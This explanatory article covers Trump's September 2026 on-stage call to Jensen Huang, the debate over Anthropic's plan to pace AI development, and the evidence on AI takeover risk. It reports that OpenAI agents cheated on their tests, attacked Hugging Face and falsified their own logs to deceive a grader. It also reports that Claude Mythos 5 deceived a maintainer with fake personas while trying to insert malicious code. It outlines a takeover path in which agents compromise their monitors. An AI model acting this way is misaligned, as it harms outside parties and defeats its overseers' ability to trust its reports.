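# Donald Trump's phone call to Jensen Huang at the All-In Summit, September 2026

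## The calls to slow AI development and the backlash against them

On 14 September 2026 President Donald Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was giving an interview on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put the call on speakerphone, and the audience heard Trump dismiss fears of an AI takeover, in which people permanently lose control to AI systems, as "a hoax". Two days earlier the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, had asked the industry to slow down, and leading figures at three of its rivals had publicly agreed.

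Nvidia designs the processors that companies use to train and run most advanced AI models. It started in 1993 with graphics chips for video games. The same kind of chip later proved suitable for neural networks, because graphics and neural networks both require many simple calculations at once. Huang co-founded the company and has run it ever since. Scribner (2026) noted in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* that Nvidia has "an enormous stake in the continued success of AI".

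The crowd at the All-In Summit applauded the call. The summit is the conference of the *All-In* podcast, whose four hosts are all technology investors. *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them as David Sacks, Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis and David Friedberg. Sacks has the closest tie to the government. Trump named him White House "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024, and he was still advising the president in late 2026.

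### From the July letter to Coxon's resignation

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI systems themselves. "Frontier" refers to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

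Six weeks later, a resignation reached far more people than the letter had. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text. On the evening of 8 September, US time, he announced on X that he had left Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the posts, the first of which had drawn 172 million views.

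Coxon's second post made a narrower and more checkable claim, that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that senior staff tone this down for the press. Less than ninety minutes later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right about the belief. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, though he thought the company was trying its best. The exchange is good evidence of what insiders think but weaker evidence about the danger itself because, as Mok points out, such percentages are personal estimates over a more or less arbitrary period.

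### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the following Saturday. The essay argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, a view Amodei came to after two developments changed his mind (Amodei, 2026).

One was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI had become good at helping to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Amodei writes that, left unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems.

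The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on a computer by themselves) got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack it. They also tried to break into the software that was grading their performance. Amodei concedes that the episode is easy to dismiss because the damage was small and nobody was hurt. But he fears that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

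The reasoning depends on the assumption that capability will rise faster than alignment improves. If the two rose together, the July incident would be weak evidence about a swarm in 2027. News reports tended to drop the forecast's range, March to September 2027, and keep only its near end. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, writes of agent swarms taking over the internet "as soon as six months from now". Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, identifies the botnet forecast as the part of the essay that events can test, because it includes a mechanism, a date and a sum of money.

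Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside safety testers work inside each AI company with access like that of its staff. Amodei gives METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, as an example. The testers check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model.
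- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic unilaterally committed to accepting embedded evaluators immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Under the terms Parekh describes, the evaluators get desks, badges and company laptops, and may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic may redact passages only for security, legal or commercial reasons or to protect a third party's confidentiality, and the evaluators may tell the public when a redaction mattered.

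For coordination among democracies, Amodei wants voluntary industry standards along with regulation that covers every US frontier company, so that none loses business by being careful. He prefers "checkpoints" tied to what a model can do over limits on ingredients such as computing power, which he thinks companies could game more easily. For example, a model able to break out of the usual sealed environments for testing software (sandboxes) would need certified alignment properties before release.

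According to Parekh, the essay ranks four possible agreements with China by how likely they are. A ban on using AI for biological weapons is feasible. Testing before release through a global standards body is possible but hard to enforce. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, is on the edge of possible, and a full pause is unlikely any time soon. Amodei also argues that how far the democracies can slow down depends on the size of their lead. He therefore wants tight US export controls on chips, with no advanced chips going to China, which would directly affect Nvidia's business.

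### Pacing and a pause

Amodei calls for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which models gain capabilities while development continues. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he writes, and he expects progress under his plan to "still seem fast". A checkpoint might hold back the release of one model, but the company could keep working on it and on others. A pause, by contrast, means stopping the development of more capable models for a time. Most headlines used the word "slowdown", which covers both, so someone who read only the headlines could not have told which one Amodei wanted.

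Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. He asked then what anyone would do with the extra time, and he compares studying the alignment of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

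People who want a pause dispute that figure. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that the US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, Lifland would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed. Much of the disagreement is about how long safety research will take, which both sides are guessing because the work has not been done yet.

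Amodei's September essay did not quantify the slower pace. In its sequel, published on 30 November, he wrote that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Olle Häggström had already compared the original plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and braking from 90 km/h to 50. In a scathing response, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises the lower speed to 85 and argues that the driver has to stop the car. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in the sequel, so the two camps were no closer to agreement by the end of the year.

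### The endorsements

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, posted "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Axios, quoted by Mok, wrote that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That can be true only of recent calls, because Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*).

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, followed at half past twelve. He agreed on the need for pacing and said OpenAI would take in independent evaluators too. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) quotes him as saying that the subject had been "a primary topic of discussions" at the company in recent weeks. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. In an interview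 released that Saturday, Altman said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through. He pointed to his company's proposal for an industry-wide standards body. Parekh also counts Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters.

The endorsements differed in strength. Altman promised to act, while Musk wrote only three words and Hassabis approved of the direction. Another company made a matching commitment that day on only one of the plan's three steps, embedded evaluators.

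### The objections

Investors and Silicon Valley sceptics doubted that the danger justified slowing down, or that the companies were sincere. Parekh, who writes a newsletter on the AI business, sided with Huang against the call to action and regarded the July swarm as "growing pains rather than a great escape". Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has worked on human-level AI for decades, calls the proposed slowdown dubious and discusses it as a case of self-deception in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026). Axios (December 2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks dismissed Amodei's more detailed November plan as "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Amodei had anticipated that charge in the September essay. Others, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to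 China*, argued that the United States must not slow down because China would then overtake it.

Dave Karpf, who studies the internet and politics at George Washington University, objects on different grounds. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere and that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but not that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf replies that the government places supervisors in banks and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would have no such backing.

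Karpf also raises the issue of pay, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that, Karpf argues, will sooner or later apply to join the Anthropic staff working beside them. If they earn as much, the money has to come from the same funders who have invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

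This is a strong argument against Anthropic's practice so far of inviting evaluators in on its own terms. Evaluators who are free to publish can embarrass the company but can't stop it. The argument is weaker against the rest of the plan, because Amodei does ask governments to make evaluators compulsory. Karpf answers that Amodei favours only regulation that would require every company to do what Anthropic already does. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, enforce the rules more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products do. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

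The quick run of endorsements also led to a lawsuit. Mok said the posts of 12 September "almost seem coordinated", and on 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. US courts require evidence of an actual agreement in such cases, and similar statements on the same day do not prove one by themselves. The plan still raises an antitrust problem, because although competitors can usually share testing methods with little legal risk, a joint limit on how fast their products improve looks much more like the restraint of trade that antitrust law forbids.

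Amodei had acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they do not oppose the talks and propose a way to structure them.

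### What Trump had said before the call

The waiver, the compulsory evaluators and any treaty with China all depended on Washington, and Trump had made his view known before he called Huang. Stanciuc records that he had already dismissed fears of extinction outright. According to Grech, Trump also rejected pacing during a visit to Ireland, saying it would give China an advantage and blaming the worry on unnamed "negative forces". Grech dates these remarks only to before 14 September. Parekh's newsletter, sent in the early hours of that Monday, reported that Washington had already declined Amodei's proposal and left the matter to the companies.

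According to Parekh, Amodei asked the government in June to block dangerous AI, and days later officials took Anthropic's best models off the market for about three weeks over a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Outside experts said the same weakness affected every frontier model.

On the day of the call, Trump went further than he had in Ireland. Grech quotes him as calling the premise a "sick conspiracy" and saying that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Three days later, according to Grech, neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had endorsed that Saturday.

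## What Trump and Huang said on the call

The call lasted about four minutes. *All-In* later titled its video of the interview "The Doomer Hoax, Superintelligence is Here, and The Future of AI" and credited Trump as a featured guest, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump he agrees*. "Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe.

Several news reports quote the call, and their transcriptions differ in small ways that don't change the meaning. For example, Scribner quotes Huang as saying "the AI race of America", while Ramesh (2026), in *Nvidia CEO takes unexpected Trump call on stage to dismiss AI risks*, has "the AI race in America". The reporters' paraphrases vary more, and some state Trump's claims more strongly than his quoted words do.

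### The course of the call

Huang was midway through the interview on Monday morning when his phone rang, according to Stanciuc. *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Huang answered and told Trump he was "speaking with the world". Huang had some trouble with the speakerphone. According to Stanciuc, Trump joked that the man behind the world's most complex chips "can't figure out" how to work a phone.

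Trump then turned to the previous week's warnings. "The robots will not be taking over," he said, and he added that AI would not take over the world either. He called "the whole thing" a hoax. Kobie also quotes him as saying "I'm telling you, it's all a hoax", immediately before he said that data centres are great. A data centre is a building full of computers used to train AI models and run them for users.

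That quick change of subject makes it unclear how much Trump meant by "all". Scribner takes the hoax to be the recent warnings of catastrophe, which fits the sentences about robots. But in a social media post earlier that day, which appears in The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax'*, Trump wrote that the people who say AI will destroy the world and that data centres are bad for a neighbourhood are the same people who had warned about climate change, so he may have had both complaints in mind on the call.

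Trump told Huang that data centres make people and states wealthy. He criticised US states that refuse to permit new ones, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. "It's the oil of the next 20, 25 years," he said, and "bigger than the internet". He did not make clear whether "it" meant data centres or AI itself.

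According to Bloomberg's transcription, Trump then said the pushback against AI was "playing right into the hands of a lot of people" who "don't want to see it happen". He added, "And that could be political people. It could also be China."

A campaign that plays into China's hands benefits China, but China need not have started it or even know about it. Trump's quoted words, which he hedged twice with "could", are therefore weaker than two newspapers' summaries of them. The Straits Times summarises the passage as a charge that the push for a slowdown was politically motivated or "a Chinese scheme", and The Jerusalem Post reports Trump as claiming that China and perhaps some politicians "were behind" it. The Jerusalem Post's headline also mentions Democrats, which comes from his posts that day. He went much further in those posts, calling his opponents "revolutionaries for a bad and evil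 cause" and predicting that people would soon find out whom his opponents were working for.

The reports also differ on whom Trump was accusing of helping China. Bloomberg describes him as speaking of the pushback in general, which would include residents who object to a nearby data centre. The Jerusalem Post begins the sentence with "They" and adds in brackets that he meant the leaders of the AI industry. In that version, he was accusing Amodei, Altman and the others who had called for pacing two days earlier.

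Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir." According to Ramesh, he also agreed when Trump said he believed Huang shared his view of AI. Huang told Trump "you saw through all of that", which PC Gamer quoted in its headline. The headline also described Huang as agreeing that the "doomsayers" are perpetrating a hoax, but reporters do not quote him using the word "hoax".

Trump then added a qualification that Scribner, Ramesh and The Straits Times all leave out. The Jerusalem Post quotes him as saying, "We have to be a little bit careful." He said things had to be done "prudently", but that this "doesn't mean that we will stop an industry". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole thing is a hoax, since there would be little to be careful about if every warning were false. Trump did not say which risks called for care or what being careful would involve, but in this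 remark he accepted some caution and objected only to measures that would stop the industry.

Trump told Huang he was with him "all the way" and offered what he called an expression of his own: "Whoever wins AI will win." Huang's longest reply probably came at this point, because it also uses the verb "win". He said "We're going to make sure that everybody wins", and named every industry, company and state. Trump finished by saying that "we can't let this kind of stuff happen", and that this "includes very much data centers". He obviously meant opposition to data centres, although taken literally he was promising to prevent the centres themselves. The slip is a reason not to read too much into the pronouns on this call.

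The crowd applauded the exchange. The order of the remarks is less certain than their wording, because news reports put the most striking quotation first. Kobie begins with the line about robots, while The Jerusalem Post puts it immediately before the remark about being careful. Trump may therefore have qualified his denial almost immediately.

A longer account of the call also circulated online. On the evening of 14 September a user of the forum Free Republic posted a summary of the video by Grok, the chatbot built into X (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026, *Amazing moment as President Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). The Jerusalem Post confirms two of the remarks in it, the one about acting prudently and the one about winning AI. Four others remain unconfirmed:

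- a reference to Trump's uncle, a professor at MIT
- a story about Google wanting to build in Finland
- a figure of roughly $20 trillion in investment commitments
- a promise by Huang to call back later

The summary also seems to attribute one of Huang's remarks to Trump. It says Trump wants every industry, company and state to win, but Scribner and Ramesh both quote Huang saying this.

### Whether anyone planned the call

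Scribner and Compton (2026, *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit*) both call the call a "surprise". Ramesh goes further and describes the conversation as "impromptu". Neither Scribner nor Ramesh explains how they know. Scribner repeats "surprise" in the opening sentence but later writes, based on social media videos, that Huang "appeared to receive" a call. Bloomberg reports only that Huang took a live call.

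The audience could not tell from the ringing phone whether Huang expected the call. He may have known about it in advance, or the hosts may have known when he did not. Trump may or may not have known that he would have an audience. He could easily have learned when Huang would be on stage from Sacks, his adviser and one of the hosts, but that shows only that someone could have arranged the call.

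Huang struggled with the speakerphone and seems to have thought Trump needed telling that other people were listening. These details suggest that nobody had rehearsed the call, because people who stage a call from a president usually sort out the sound beforehand, but Huang may still have been expecting it. Even if an assistant had passed him the phone, that would prove little, since people who speak on stage often leave their phones with staff.

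The two men's habits don't settle the question either. Boak's *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (2026) quotes Huang in its headline as saying that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night", so a call without an appointment would have been normal. In October 2025, however, Huang had said that all of Trump's calls came at "10:30 at night his time", according to Axios' *Trump looms large over Nvidia conference* (2025). A call on a Los Angeles morning doesn't fit that pattern. Perhaps Trump knew that Huang was on stage, or perhaps he had AI on his mind, having spent part of the day posting about it.

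On this evidence, it is somewhat more likely than not that the call caught Huang unprepared. It is unclear whether Trump knew about the audience, but this matters less because he had already called the fears a hoax in his posts that day and was repeating that message. If Huang had no warning, he was improvising answers to a president in front of an applauding crowd, so his agreement is weak evidence of what he thinks. With warning, he would have had time to decide how far to agree.

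### What Huang would not "let happen"

Huang's reply became one of the most quoted lines of the call, and its meaning depends on what "that" refers to. PC Gamer takes "that" to be a slowdown, reporting in its subheading that "on slowing down AI", Huang says Nvidia is "not going to let that happen". If that reading is right, Huang was promising to block the plan Amodei had published on Saturday.

In Bloomberg's transcription of Trump's remark about political people and China, the opponents "don't want to see it happen". "It" most naturally means the growth of AI and the building of data centres, which Trump had been praising. Stanciuc paraphrases the remark as saying that those people don't want America to succeed, and puts Huang's reply directly after it. If the paraphrase is right, Huang was promising that America would not fail, which hardly anyone on either side of the argument would oppose.

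Huang was repeating Trump, which is the best clue to what "that" meant. In The Jerusalem Post's transcription, Trump first says "we're not going to let that happen", and Huang answers "You are right" before repeating the sentence. The transcription is loose in places, so its exact wording is weak evidence, but the order makes sense and explains the "sir". "That" therefore referred to whatever Trump had in mind. Trump had just described people who do not want AI to go ahead, so he meant that he would not let them get their way.

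A slowdown would be one way for them to get it, so PC Gamer's reading is not entirely wrong. Refusing permits for data centres would be another way. Trump did not separate the two, and Huang agreed to all of it in a single sentence. The word "we" is just as ambiguous. PC Gamer takes it to mean Nvidia, but Huang was repeating the president's "we" and more likely meant the country or its government. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and cannot stop one of them from training its models more slowly.

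A third reading, that Huang was vowing to prevent an AI takeover, is possible if the line is read alone but makes little sense in context. Trump had just said that no takeover was coming, so Huang had no reason to promise to stop one.

Huang's other remarks in the interview also suggest that the line was not a promise to fight every slowdown. According to Scribner, he advised any AI company that feels it is "out of control" to pace itself or pause. That advice is compatible with agreeing with Trump that opponents of AI should not be able to halt the American industry. Huang's reply on the phone doesn't make clear what he thought of the harder case, in which all the leading companies slow down together or a government forces them to.

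### The claims Trump made

Trump made six claims on the call and gave almost no evidence for any of them, which is normal for a four-minute phone call.

1. AI will not take over the world, and the warnings that it might are "a hoax". The prediction and the accusation are separate, because people can sincerely warn of something that never happens.
2. The pushback against AI helps "political people" who want to stop it, and may help China.
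3. "Whoever wins AI will win." Trump did not say what counts as winning AI, or what the winner gets.
4. The United States can develop AI "prudently" without stopping the industry.
5. Data centres make people and states wealthy, so states are wrong to refuse permits for them.
6. AI, or the data centres that run it, will be "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and is "bigger than the internet".

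## Trump's claim that AI takeover is a hoax

When Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, he was claiming that AI will not take control from people. Because a hoax is a deliberate deception, he was also claiming that those who warn of a takeover do not believe their own warnings.

These claims need different evidence. A neighbour with nothing to gain may sincerely warn a homeowner that the roof is about to collapse, and still be wrong. A roofer who gives the same warning in the hope of a repair job may be right. The roofer's warning is a hoax only if the roofer thinks the roof is sound. The roofer's need for work is a good reason to get a second opinion, but it doesn't show whether the roof is sound.

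### Trump's reasons

On the call, Trump gave no reason to think AI will not take over. His remarks about "political people" and China were about motives, specifically who would gain from the pushback.

His other statements that day come closer to an argument. In one post he grouped the people who warn about AI with those who had warned about climate change, implying that they had been wrong before. But many of the September warnings came from people who build AI systems, and they should be judged on their record on AI. Trump also said that the United States has tools to keep AI safe, according to a headline in The Straits Times. This is a better reason, since a danger that people can control need not end in a takeover, but it implies that there is something to control. Two incidents in July 2026 showed how the existing controls performed.

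### The attack on Hugging Face

Amodei's essay relied heavily on the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two members of METR's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

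The agents were trying to pass the test. Many looked for ways to cheat because faults in the test had left their tasks with no solution. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated grader would read the record of their work and fail any that had cheated. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn more about the grader. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

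Some of these agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others, which is quite different from ordinary cheating by a single AI model. Agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found falsified entries, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In a summary published the next day under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, describes these entries as easy-to-notice tests. The agents were trying to deceive the grader, and Greenblatt adds that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

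OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt notes that agents had begun using such message boards during training in May, and that the break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. METR's figures therefore don't cover the whole episode.

### The attack on a software project

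Less than two weeks later, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, also went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a hacking challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the open internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the 10 runs, or about one in five of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it.

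In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used software project. It used the accounts of several people it had invented to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

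AISI asks readers to interpret the incident with caution. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the model did not break out of anything. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. These faults explain only part of the behaviour, because the agent also attacked in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

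The model may have thought its targets were part of the exercise. AISI's researchers tested this explanation by replaying the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Anthropic had found two related faults in its own security tests: a tendency to disregard evidence that the internet was real and a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

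*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) explains that this matters beyond testing because companies increasingly give AI models long tasks without human supervision, and a model that can convince itself that its victims aren't real is poorly suited to such work.

### How far the incidents fall short of a takeover

In both incidents, people temporarily lost control of AI agents, which did things their operators had not asked for. In AISI's case, the agents continued for up to three days before anyone noticed. This is direct evidence against the view that AI systems only do what people tell them to.

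A takeover, by contrast, would be irreversible. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm, and the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended. Neither group of agents had the means to resist being switched off. Their goal was also modest. An agent that breaks rules to pass a test has a reason to stop once it passes, but holding power over people would require a goal that lasts beyond the test.

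Waseem Ahmed, a security engineer quoted by SecurityBrief UK, made a similar point about the AISI incident, describing it as goal-seeking behaviour and not a loss of control in the popular sense. "'AI went rogue' misses it," Ahmed said. His correction to the more excited headlines is fair but only partly reassuring. People who fear a takeover generally expect AI to treat people as obstacles to some goal, as Mythos 5 treated the maintainer, rather than to develop malice.

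One of METR's investigators thinks the gap is much smaller than it looks. In a personal essay, Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, compares the July attack with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers. By that comparison the attack feels to Cotra "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The rest of the way, as Cotra imagines it, runs through the AI company itself:

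1. Agents set up a hidden operation on the company's computers. Cotra thinks frontier agents will probably be capable of this within six months.
2. They compromise the systems that are supposed to detect them, and recruit newer and more capable models.
3. The company hands more and more of its work to these models, until the hidden group controls how it develops AI.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same models, which puts real power within the group's reach.

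The 50% figure is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring progress towards a takeover. Cotra gives reasons for thinking the first step is near, but the later steps depend on companies and governments handing over more work for a long time without noticing the problem. Cotra also acknowledges that the July agents were "not trying very hard to be sneaky". The essay's most troubling point is that they might have tried harder if they had set out to fool human investigators instead of a grader.

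Much therefore depends on whether people keep getting visible warnings, because societies learn to control dangerous technologies by responding to them. A human maintainer and a routine security alarm limited the damage in AISI's test, and the institute has since begun adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. But AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

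### Expert estimates of catastrophe

The incidents cannot settle whether AI will ever take over, which is a matter of forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of members of the public, "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and a panel of AI experts. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, before either incident. It defined a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The table gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes one.

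| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Among the same experts, the median forecast was a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by the end of 2050, meaning an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

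*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects published estimates of the chance of "doom" that range from effectively zero to 99.9%, the figure given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, put it at 10–20% and 20% respectively. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median chance of human extinction or something similar was 5%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, while the mean for extinction within 100 years was 14.4%. A mean so far above the median indicates that a minority gave very high figures.

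None of these numbers is the probability of a takeover. A terrorist who used AI to make a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe without the AI controlling anything, and AI systems could in principle take control without killing anyone. Some people also count only extinction as "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. That supports Huang's complaint, made in the same interview, that predictions of the end of the world are "not grounded in science", but it applies equally to confident predictions that nothing will happen.

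Researchers at University College London have made a well-supported sceptical case. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and draw attention to extreme promises and threats. They surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, in what they believe is the largest survey of its kind. According to the team's account for RAI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the survey asked "What worries you most about AI?" and received answers from more than 90 countries. Only 3% of the researchers named a threat to human existence. On this view, a small and well-publicised minority is preoccupied with takeover, which distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* list discrimination, privacy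 and labour rights among the neglected problems.

The finding is strong evidence that most AI researchers do not spend their time worrying about extinction, but weaker evidence that they think it impossible, because the question asked only for their greatest worry. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well name disinformation, which is happening now, so the median of 5% and the figure of 3% can both be right. The answers also predate the first attack on a company by a swarm of agents by two years. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the team collected them in the summer of 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

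Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents had a different reason for optimism. They expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective measures long before one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. These respondents took the danger seriously and still gave low estimates, so their argument is harder to answer than a bare denial. It fails if the early disasters are hard to see, as Cotra fears, or if governments treat them as hoaxes.

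Trump may well be right that AI will not take over the world. Most of the estimates above put the chance of even a catastrophe well below 50 per cent, and no AI system has come close to gaining control that people could not take back. But he stated the prediction as a certainty. In the July incidents, AI systems deceived people and cooperated against their operators' wishes, which is evidence against that certainty. Even a chance of a few per cent would be far too high to dismiss, given what is at stake.

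### The case that the warnings are insincere

Critics who doubt the sincerity of the warnings have mostly targeted Anthropic, which had much to gain from attention. The company was preparing to go public when Amodei published his essay, and investors who think its product could overpower humanity are likely to think it can also do a lot of profitable work. Huang suggested something similar about alarm over AI and cybersecurity at a Goldman Sachs conference a few days before the summit. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," he said, according to Scribner.

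David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture suggests another motive, which is that a company could use fear of a takeover to obtain a law that protects its position. A large company that already follows safety rules loses little when the government makes them compulsory, while its smaller rivals have to find the staff and money to comply. Sacks directed the charge at Amodei's November plan, but it applies equally to the September proposal that every frontier company should accept the evaluators Anthropic had already agreed to.

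Anthropic's conduct is harder to defend than its motives. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause under certain conditions regardless of what its rivals did. Seven months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. In the September essay, he warned that AI able to build its own successors could advance beyond human control, and acknowledged that this process was starting at Anthropic too. Jacob Coxon had accused the company of racing towards it when he resigned.

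Coxon accuses Anthropic of taking a real danger too lightly. This is damaging to the company but gives little support to Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax.

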